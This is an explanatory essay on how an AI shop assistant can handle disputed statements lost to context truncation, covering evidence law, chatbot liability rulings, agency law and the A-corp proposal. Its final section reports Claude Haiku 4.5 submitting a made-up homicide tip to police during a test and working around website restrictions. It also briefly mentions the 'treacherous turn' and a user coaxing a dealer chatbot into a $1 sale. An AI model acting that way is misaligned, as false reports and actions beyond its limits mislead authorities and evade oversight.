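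If the assistant instead accepts the claim outright and says "Yes, I promised that", it implies a memory it doesn't have, and a customer who learns that this works could claim a promise of half price next time. Still, the shop might reasonably decide not to argue over $40. Suppose 100 customers claim a waiver and 80 of them are right. Refusing them all overcharges the 80 by $3,200 in total. Accepting every claim costs the shop $800 in waivers it never offered, or $8 per claim, so checking saves the shop money only if it costs less than $8 per claim. A shop that prefers not to check can have the assistant say "I'll take the fee off", which is honest whether or not there was a promise.

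An apology such as "I'm sorry I forgot my promise" admits to something that may not have happened. Confessions are also easy to prompt, as with the one Summer Yue got from her email agent.

The remaining option is for the assistant to say that it can no longer see the earlier text and to get the transcript. This takes time, and if the customer has to find and paste the message herself, she is doing work that the shop's software made necessary, so the assistant should fetch the shop's own copy if it can. It should also check the turns it can still see for evidence of the earlier statement. If it wrote at turn 20 that the sofa would cost $900 delivered, answering "I can't tell" understates the evidence in her favor.

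### When a record can replace a memory

When a witness has forgotten something she once knew, a lawyer can show her a document to jog her memory. If that works, she testifies from memory. If it fails, the court may accept a record she made earlier in place of the memory. Smith warns in *Hearsay Exceptions* that people often confuse these two procedures. Only the second fits the shop's assistant, because reading a pasted message does not bring back anything else the assistant could compare it with.

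Rule 803(5) of the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* calls this a recorded recollection and sets three conditions:

1. The witness once knew about the matter but now cannot recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately.
2. She made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in her memory.
3. The record accurately reflects what she knew.

The drafting committee's notes explain that such a record is trustworthy because someone made it while events were fresh. They concede that forgetting does not make a record more accurate. The committee required forgetting anyway, because otherwise lawyers and claims adjusters could prepare careful statements for a lawsuit and use them instead of live testimony.

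North Carolina's version of the rule treats a witness who denies the statement differently from one who has forgotten the matter. A court cannot admit a record this way if the witness recants or denies it, according to the UNC School of Government's *Recorded Recollection [Rule 803(5)]*. The shop's assistant should be just as careful not to deny a statement merely because it can no longer see it.

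These conditions are useful here for testing whether records are good, but they don't predict how a lawsuit would go. In court, the customer probably wouldn't need Rule 803(5). According to the committee's notes, the rule against secondhand evidence does not apply when a statement matters only because someone made it, as a promise does.

| Record | Did its author have turn 4? | What supports its accuracy? |
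|---|---|---|
| Shop's log | Yes, word for word | The software logs every chat automatically |
| Customer's screenshot | Yes, if it is genuine | Her word, though she gains $40 if the shop believes her |
| First summary | Yes, but it condenses the text | Nothing, unless someone checked it against the turns |
| Summary of that summary | No | Nothing, unless the first summary was accurate |

### Would a summary qualify?

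A model-written summary meets the second condition better than one might expect. If the software compacts the conversation at turn 36, the model writing the summary still has the exact words of turn 4, whereas a person's memory of them would have faded. But the model may overlook them, as models in the compaction experiments often did with instructions from the start of a long conversation. A second compaction is worse because the model writing it has only the first summary to work from.

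Accuracy is the harder condition to meet. A witness might say, "I don't remember the accident, but I always wrote down license plates correctly." The assistant at turn 51 cannot vouch in this way for a summary, which a different model may have written. The summary "discussed returns, delivery and price" would be too vague even if someone vouched for it.

The shop could fix much of this before it discards anything. The rule accepts a record that the witness adopted while her memory was fresh, and the committee's notes allow several people to share the observing and recording. The software could likewise show the customer a short list at turn 36, such as "delivery fee waived, returns free for 60 days, total $1,240", and ask her to confirm it. It could also check the list against the original turns and the shop's policy, which might catch the two false statements.

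A summary may also omit the waiver. Under Rule 803(7), a missing entry can be evidence that something did not happen, but only if the business regularly recorded matters of that kind and the records seem trustworthy. A summarizer that often omits promises does not meet this standard.

Suppose that, before anyone reads the summary, the customer is as likely to be right as wrong, and that the summarizer never invents promises. If it drops one promise in five, a summary that doesn't mention the waiver lowers the chance that she is right from 50% to about 17%. If it drops promises as often as Chen's summaries dropped rules (63 times in 81), the chance falls only to about 44%. The shop needs to know how often its summarizer drops promises before it concludes from the summary that no waiver was promised.

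### Questioning a witness who has forgotten

Even when the record is good, the other side has to question a witness who can't explain it. *Confronting Memory Loss* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2020) describes the difficulty as a gap in time between testimony and cross-examination. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether questioning such a witness is still useful enough to make a trial fair.

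In April 1982, someone beat John Foster, a counselor at a federal prison in California, with a metal pipe and fractured his skull. A week later, Foster could not name his attacker. On May 5, he named James Owens to an FBI agent and picked out his photograph. At the trial, Foster clearly remembered identifying Owens, but he could not remember seeing his attacker or whether a hospital visitor had suggested Owens's name. One hospital record indicated that he had blamed someone else.

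The jury convicted Owens, and the Supreme Court held that using Foster's earlier statement did not violate Owens's right to confront the witnesses against him. Justice Scalia wrote that the Constitution guarantees an opportunity to cross-examine, but not that the cross-examination will succeed. Owens's lawyer could still use Foster's memory loss to cast doubt on the identification. Scalia saw no constitutional problem with a witness who says he no longer knows whether the defendant attacked him, but that he told the police earlier he believed so.

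Justice Brennan, one of two U.S. Supreme Court justices who dissented, argued that Owens's real accuser was the Foster of May 1982, who never testified. In Brennan's view, the Foster who appeared in court was only a "conduit for stale and inscrutable evidence", because no question could show whether his identification was reliable.

Brennan's description fits the shop's assistant better than it fits Foster, who at least remembered speaking to the agent. After reading the log, the assistant could truthfully say, "The saved conversation shows that I wrote this." But anyone else with the log could report the same thing, and if asked why it made the promise, the assistant would be guessing.

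Owens's jury had to decide whether Foster's identification was true, which no record of the interview could settle. The customer only has to show that the assistant wrote the promise, and a reliable log is enough for that. Comparing the log with the shop's policy also shows that the assistant told her the wrong return period.

### Can a model recognize its own words?

If a model could tell its own sentences from other people's, it might be able to check a pasted promise without a log. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models do react differently to their own text. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using entropy:

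H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible token, and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. They repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. Overall, they report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. In comparisons with other models' answers, the effect was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It also appeared when they presented the text as a user's message, which is where a pasted promise would be.

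But low entropy shows only that the text resembles what the model would write, not that the model wrote it in this conversation. "We'll waive the delivery fee" might look just as familiar if the assistant had written it to another customer, or if this customer had invented it in the assistant's usual style. A single quoted sentence also gives much less evidence than a full answer.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama could report that part of an answer was not its own. They asked it to think of a food, for example, but started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone had supplied the beginning. In the five topics where short insertions were reliably detectable, Llama's probability of saying yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

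To find out how the model knew, they replaced the intermediate results it had stored for the question with those for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When nothing had been inserted, a similar swap could make the model wrongly report an insertion in all eight subjects they tried. The model was apparently comparing its answer with an intention it had stored while reading the question. Truncation removes both the customer's message at turn 4 and the reply, so the assistant has no stored intention to compare with her quotation.

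These models are well behind the best current ones, and the prompts were simple, so newer models may do better. Bias is another problem. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models claimed successful past work as their own more readily than failed work. Customers are most likely to dispute an assistant's failures, so its opinion about whether it wrote them should be given little weight.

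### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to own its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-reproach. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, admit what it does not know, and do what it says it will do. Anthropic recognizes that Claude often cannot remember previous interactions.

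OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has similar aims. It calls for models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence, abilities and actions, and accountable for their mistakes, especially consequential ones. It also warns that constantly apologizing for small slips can distract.

When a user quotes an earlier statement that the assistant can no longer see, the assistant can't honestly admit to making it, because it doesn't know whether it did. A conditional admission, such as "if I told you that, I was wrong", lets it take responsibility and stay honest. People distrust this wording from a human, who usually knows what he said, but the assistant really doesn't know. Once a transcript confirms that it made the statement, it should admit the mistake without the "if".

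Being forthright about its abilities also means the assistant shouldn't promise later work it can't do. "I'll ask the team and get back to you" is honest only if the assistant can reach the team and will run again when they answer. Otherwise it is what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment.

A shop cannot assume that its assistant will follow these documents. Anthropic says some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution. OpenAI encourages developers to keep their customization within the Model Spec's stronger principles, but does not require them to. The shop should therefore put its own rule for disputed statements in the assistant's standing instructions.

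### A reply for each statement

For the promise, the assistant might write:

> I can no longer see the start of our conversation, so I can't tell yet whether I promised that. I'm opening the shop's saved copy now. Could you wait to pay until I've checked? If the copy shows the promise, I'll take the $40 off this order, subject to any conditions I gave.

The opening sentence gives the real reason for the uncertainty, and "yet" makes clear that the assistant isn't refusing to answer. The assistant can say "I'm opening the shop's saved copy now" only if it calls the necessary tool in the same turn. Without such a tool, it should ask her to paste the message or tell her how to reach someone who can look it up. Asking her not to pay keeps her from losing $40 in the meantime. The last sentence commits the assistant to keeping the promise, not just apologizing for it, so the shop must have authorized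 this and given the assistant a way to change the price. The reply mentions conditions because her quotation may have left one out. It doesn't include an apology because the assistant doesn't yet know of anything to apologize for.

For the return period, suppose the assistant can still see turn 12, where it advised her to order now because she could return the sofa after moving house in five weeks:

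> Returns are free for 30 days, not 60. I can't see the message you mean, but I probably wrote it, because I later told you that you could return the sofa after your move in five weeks. That advice was wrong too, and I'm sorry. If you were counting on 60 days, I suggest waiting before you order. I can send this conversation to the shop's staff, who can decide whether to give you the longer period.

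The assistant gives the correct period first because she needs it whatever the transcript shows, and "not 60" withdraws the earlier figure. It can say "probably" because five weeks is 35 days, so its advice makes sense with a 60-day period but not with a 30-day one. It can apologize for that advice without an "if" because the advice is still in its context window. Asking her to wait keeps her from buying on false terms, and the final offer leaves the decision to people who can make an exception. As with the promise, the assistant should make that offer only if it has a way to send the conversation.

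For the total, it can do most of the work without the transcript:

> Your three items come to $1,420: $900 for the sofa, $340 for the armchair and $180 for the table. I can't see the earlier total, but $1,240 is the price without the table. If I gave you that figure, I left the table out, and I'm sorry. Have you paid anything, or turned down another offer, because of that total?

Listing the prices lets her check the sum herself. The assistant uses arithmetic to explain the likely mistake about the table, so it doesn't have to pretend to remember making it. The apology is short and conditional because the error is simple and the assistant hasn't confirmed that it made it. The assistant ends with a question to find out whether she has paid $1,240 or lost a better offer. If she has, someone at the shop should read the transcript and decide what to do for her. Otherwise, she has the right total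 and nobody needs to retrieve the transcript.

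## Who answers in law for what a chatbot said?

Even if an assistant handles a disputed promise honestly, the customer may still be $40 short and need to know who owes her the money. In most cases so far, courts have looked to the company that offered the system to the public. In the best-known case, the decisive evidence was a screenshot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating this. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for CA$794.98 and another back for CA$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week, but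 Air Canada did not grant it.

The dispute went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it made the statement negligently;
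4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
5. the reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found all five. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on its website, but he saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on it. The argument that made the case famous is therefore partly his reconstruction of what the airline meant.

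He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. But he made two arithmetic errors. He added the ticket prices up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and he calculated one of the reduced fares as $10 too high, so on his own figures Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages. As with the furniture shop's $1,240, anyone who still has the separate prices can find the errors.

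The decision does not depend on whether the chatbot could still see the exchange. Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chat on February 5, 2023, 86 days after it took place, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". If the airline had kept chat logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted this one eight weeks before the email.

Air Canada was best placed to say what the bereavement fare would have been but provided no evidence of it, so Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A furniture shop that holds the log of turn 4 but does not produce it risks the same inference.

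The decision does not bind other courts. It concerned a false statement about existing terms, so it is a good guide to the 60-day figure but a poorer one to the waiver. Rivers did not decide whether a chatbot can make a new promise on its company's behalf.

### Whether later rulings agree

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeals-level court, reached much the same result in May 2026, when the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won its suit against the beauty clinic Aesthetify. The clinic's chatbot had told a visitor that the clinic's managing directors, two reality-television doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed the training.

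The clinic raised defenses that any company with a chatbot could use. It said that the system worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it gave a particular answer, that an outside firm had built it using only accurate texts, and that the public knows such systems make mistakes. The court rejected all of these defenses. It found that the clinic had put the chatbot to work and could control it, since after the complaint the clinic stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The clinic was also responsible for the outside firm. The judges added that the clinic would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them.

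The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the ruling consistent with the Canadian decision, but the remedy was different. The court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did, and awarded no compensation to anyone for relying on them. The judges did not decide whether a company is liable for a false statement that a user provokes with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

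A second German case bears more directly on lost text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, said that a Munich publisher lured customers into subscription traps, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. In an interim ruling of May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, held that these were Google's own statements, partly because none of the linked pages made the connection. Google argued that machine learning had since revised the overview, so nobody could call up the disputed text any more. The publisher had copies attached to emails and a printout of a results page, which the court accepted as sufficient evidence for an interim order. It granted most of what the publisher requested.

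American courts have not settled the question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, which means only that the suit can continue. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The journalist had not believed the claim, whereas Moffatt believed the chatbot and paid for two flights as a result.

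The clearest contrast is a case from China. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in January 2026. Neither side appealed. The court held that an AI is not a legal subject and cannot make a binding declaration of intent. According to Sixth Tone, the court also said the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf.

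The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, so a wrong answer alone does not make the provider liable. The claimant has to show that the provider was at fault, for example because it gave no clear warning or took no reasonable technical precautions.

Rivers, in *Moffatt*, and the Hangzhou court agreed that the chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers concluded that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot's words could not amount to a promise. The two results are compatible because *Moffatt* concerned a false description of the company's own terms, while the Hangzhou case concerned a wild offer that a general-purpose chatbot made during an argument.

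The $40 waiver falls between them. It is a new promise, like the 100,000 yuan, but it comes from a shop's own sales assistant and concerns the terms of a sale, which the shop invited the customer to ask the assistant about. A court that asks what a reasonable customer would have understood could easily hold the shop to the waiver, but one that follows Hangzhou would first ask whether the shop had authorized the assistant to offer discounts.

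### When an agent forgets

If a human sales clerk had run the chat, agency law would decide how far the shop answers for what the clerk said and knew. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, such as an employer, and some of what the agent knows counts in law as the principal's knowledge, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. Imputed knowledge hardly matters for the waiver, since a company can owe $40 under a promise that nobody there remembers. It matters more for the return period, because a shop that takes a customer's money while knowing it has misled her about returns behaves worse than one that does not know, and she might then accuse it of deceit as well as carelessness.

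In *The Distilled Spirits* (1870), the government had seized barrels of liquor over a tax fraud, and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an agent's knowledge of the fraud counted against the man who claimed the barrels. The Court held that what an agent learned earlier counts only if it is still in his mind when he acts for the principal. Whether it is depends on how much time has passed and on other circumstances. But a principal is "bound to recollect" whatever someone tells him directly.

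The customer might write at turn 8 that her staircase is 75 centimeters wide, and the assistant might sell her a sofa at turn 51 that won't fit up it. If the law treats the assistant as the shop's agent and the context window as the agent's mind, the shop knew about the staircase only until turn 48, when the software dropped turn 8. The input log could prove exactly when that happened. But this rule would give the shop a reason to choose a smaller window, because it would then legally know less.

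The modern rule, section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), avoids this result. The *Restatement* is the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, and many US courts follow it. Under the rule, a principal has notice of a fact if its agent knows or has reason to know it and the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule itself has exceptions for an agent who acts against the principal's interests or owes somebody else a duty of secrecy, but none for an agent who forgets. The width of a staircase is material to selling sofas, so the shop probably had notice of it from turn 8, even if the software later dropped it. "Reason to know" would also cover an assistant that could have searched the transcript but didn't.

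However, a chatbot may not be an agent. The same Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, much as Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website. This does not help the shop, because if the assistant is only an instrument, the customer told the shop itself about her staircase, and the shop must remember it even under the 1870 rule. The shop received her message even if no employee read it, just as it would have received a letter that it shredded unopened.

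### New statutes in California and the EU

California has ruled out the defense that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. The furniture shop could argue that its customer must have noticed the missing table, but not that the assistant left it out on its own. Arguing that the assistant forgot by itself would probably also fail. The statute creates no new claim, so the customer would still need to sue for something like breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation.

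The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so the customer could not use it to recover her $40. It could help her if the assistant had told her at turn 5 that the table would bear a person's weight, and the table then collapsed under her. But she would have to argue that the bad advice made the software defective, and the directive does not count information itself as a product.

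Its disclosure rules are more relevant to lost conversations. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. But this duty covers only evidence the company has at its disposal. A company that deleted the chat months earlier under an ordinary retention schedule may have nothing to disclose and could argue that the presumption does not apply.

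The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that provide and deploy them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs need not contain every word of a conversation. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not selling furniture. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

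### Who has the transcript?

None of these laws requires the furniture shop to keep its chats, so what survives depends mostly on company settings and on the customer.

| Holder | How long the copy lasts | How the customer can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | As long as she keeps her screenshot or download | She already has it |
| Shop | As long as the shop's own policy allows | By asking, by a data access request, or through a court |
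| Developer | 30 days by default for single responses at OpenAI, with no such limit for stored conversations | Usually through the shop, which holds the developer account |

In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. A chat that the shop can link to the customer's account contains a lot of this data. Californians have a similar right against larger businesses, which get 45 days to respond. The customer should ask for any summaries as well as the chat, because a summary could reveal whether the software dropped the waiver. But a company can only hand over what it still has, and EU law forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary.

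A lawsuit can interrupt deletion. American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee being sued. In 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI went further and ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months. The furniture customer can give the shop good reason to keep her chat by writing to dispute the fee. If the shop deletes chats after 30 days and she first writes on day 45, the chat will already be gone, and she will have to rely on any copy she kept.

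### Dividing responsibility at the furniture shop

The table shows who would probably be responsible for each of the three statements if a court took the approach of *Moffatt* and judged promises by what a reasonable customer would understand.

| Statement | Shop, as deployer | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns are free for 60 days | Corrects the figure and compensates her if she relied on it | May owe the shop something under their contract | Must have relied on it reasonably |
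| The $40 fee will be waived | Takes the fee off | Usually owes nothing | Must not have tricked the assistant into it |
| The total is $1,240 | Gives the right total and pays for losses its error caused | May owe the shop something under their contract | Cannot enforce a mistake she noticed |

The return period example is the closest to Moffatt's case, since in both a chatbot misstated a company's policy while the correct version was available elsewhere. The shop might blame the developer, because the standing instructions said 30 days and the model wrote 60, but that dispute is between the shop and the developer. The customer has no contract with the developer, and under the Hamm court's reasoning the shop could not avoid liability by blaming a contractor. Developers' standard terms commonly warn of errors and limit liability, so the shop, which chose to let the model answer customers without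 anyone checking, will often bear the loss.

Whether the shop owes the waiver depends on how ordinary the offer looked. Forty dollars is less than 3% of a $1,420 order, and shops often waive delivery fees. In 2023, by contrast, a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with anything he said and got it to "sell" him an SUV for $1. He could not reasonably have thought the dealer meant it. The Hamm judges did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer, and a court might well treat a promise the user coaxed out of the assistant differently from one it made without coaxing.

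For the wrong total, the customer may have a claim only for what the error cost her. If it made her lose a $1,300 offer elsewhere, she is $120 worse off at the correct price of $1,420. Her claim is weaker if she had the three prices in front of her and could have added them up herself.

Whoever chose the summarizer may be at fault for what the chatbot forgot at turn 51, but that should not change the shop's obligation to its customer. The shop still offered her free delivery, and she does not need to know which company's software lost the offer.

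### Thin and thick identity

The discussion so far has involved one shop, one assistant and one customer. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what happens when an action passes through many AI systems. In their example, set in 2030, a man lets an assistant speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and no company recognizes the one that authorized the change.

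Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human principal, who may then have to answer for it. Thick identity separates AI agents into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They want thick identity because they expect AIs to act in ways that no human reviews or can fully control. They think the law will then have to influence AIs directly, for example by taking away money that an AI needs for its goals. This works only if the penalty reaches the AI that did the harm. They say their argument is pragmatic and does not require AIs to be conscious.

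The furniture customer needs only thin identity, which the chain of custody from her transcript to the shop already establishes. Thick identity would matter if someone wanted to penalize the assistant itself. Truncation makes that harder, because a penalty can hardly deter an assistant that no longer has any record of the act or the penalty.

Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both kinds of identity through an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp. This would be a legal entity that could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans would own it and AIs would run it:

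1. An identifiable human owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can use the certificate to act for the A-corp, or give other AIs limited permission to do so.
3. Each official action carries the certificate, so anyone can trace it to the A-corp and its owner.
4. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that its AIs need, so damages reduce what they have to work with.

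The certificate establishes thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. A manager could lose the A-corp's resources by sharing control with AIs that had other goals, so it would have a reason to choose and monitor those AIs carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money, and those that remained would behave like single agents with consistent goals.

An A-corp would solve part of the memory problem because it would still owe its debts even if its AIs could not recall them, just as an ordinary company does after its staff change. But under the proposal, an action legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate, and this could hurt customers. If the furniture assistant promised free delivery in a chat message without a certificate, the A-corp could deny making the promise, and the customer could not be expected to check for one.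 A court could prevent this by holding the A-corp to any promise a reasonable customer would think it had made, although that would undermine the certificate's purpose.

Owners might also give an A-corp too little money to pay for the harm it might do. Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the victim could be left with a claim against an A-corp that can't pay. Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement might cover the victim's losses.

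Their article also discusses three broader objections. The first is that the proposal anthropomorphizes software. This has some force for today's shop assistants, whose "goals" are mostly their instructions, but less for agents that plan and spend money over long periods. The second is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. Damages would do little to deter an AI that expected to escape the law's reach. The third concerns AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment, in which humans could slowly lose control of the economy. Letting AIs run entities that accumulate property might speed this up, even if every A-corp had a human owner on paper.

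### A false tip to the police

A 2026 incident shows how thin identity can work after the run that acted has ended. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

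Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, so nobody had asked for a tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

The company found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the event. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the message in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

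On October 9, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. The company said it had notified the government agencies concerned and briefed the White House. It also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior, and said it was changing its training to make the behavior less likely.

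Anthropic was answerable here in the sense that it could explain and correct the act, and it needed nothing from the run that wrote the tip. It did not have to ask a later copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 whether it remembered Philadelphia, because it had a log, had set up the test, and could change the instructions and the training. Penalizing the original run would have been impossible and pointless, but changing the model could affect what later runs do.

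Responsibility was also unusually easy to assign in this case. Anthropic had developed the model, deployed it and written its instructions, so it had no supplier or customer to blame. At the furniture shop, those roles belong to different companies, and each may hold only part of the record. The police still depended on Anthropic to search its logs and report what it found. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the false tip would have stayed in the police department's spam folder with nothing to connect it to an AI.
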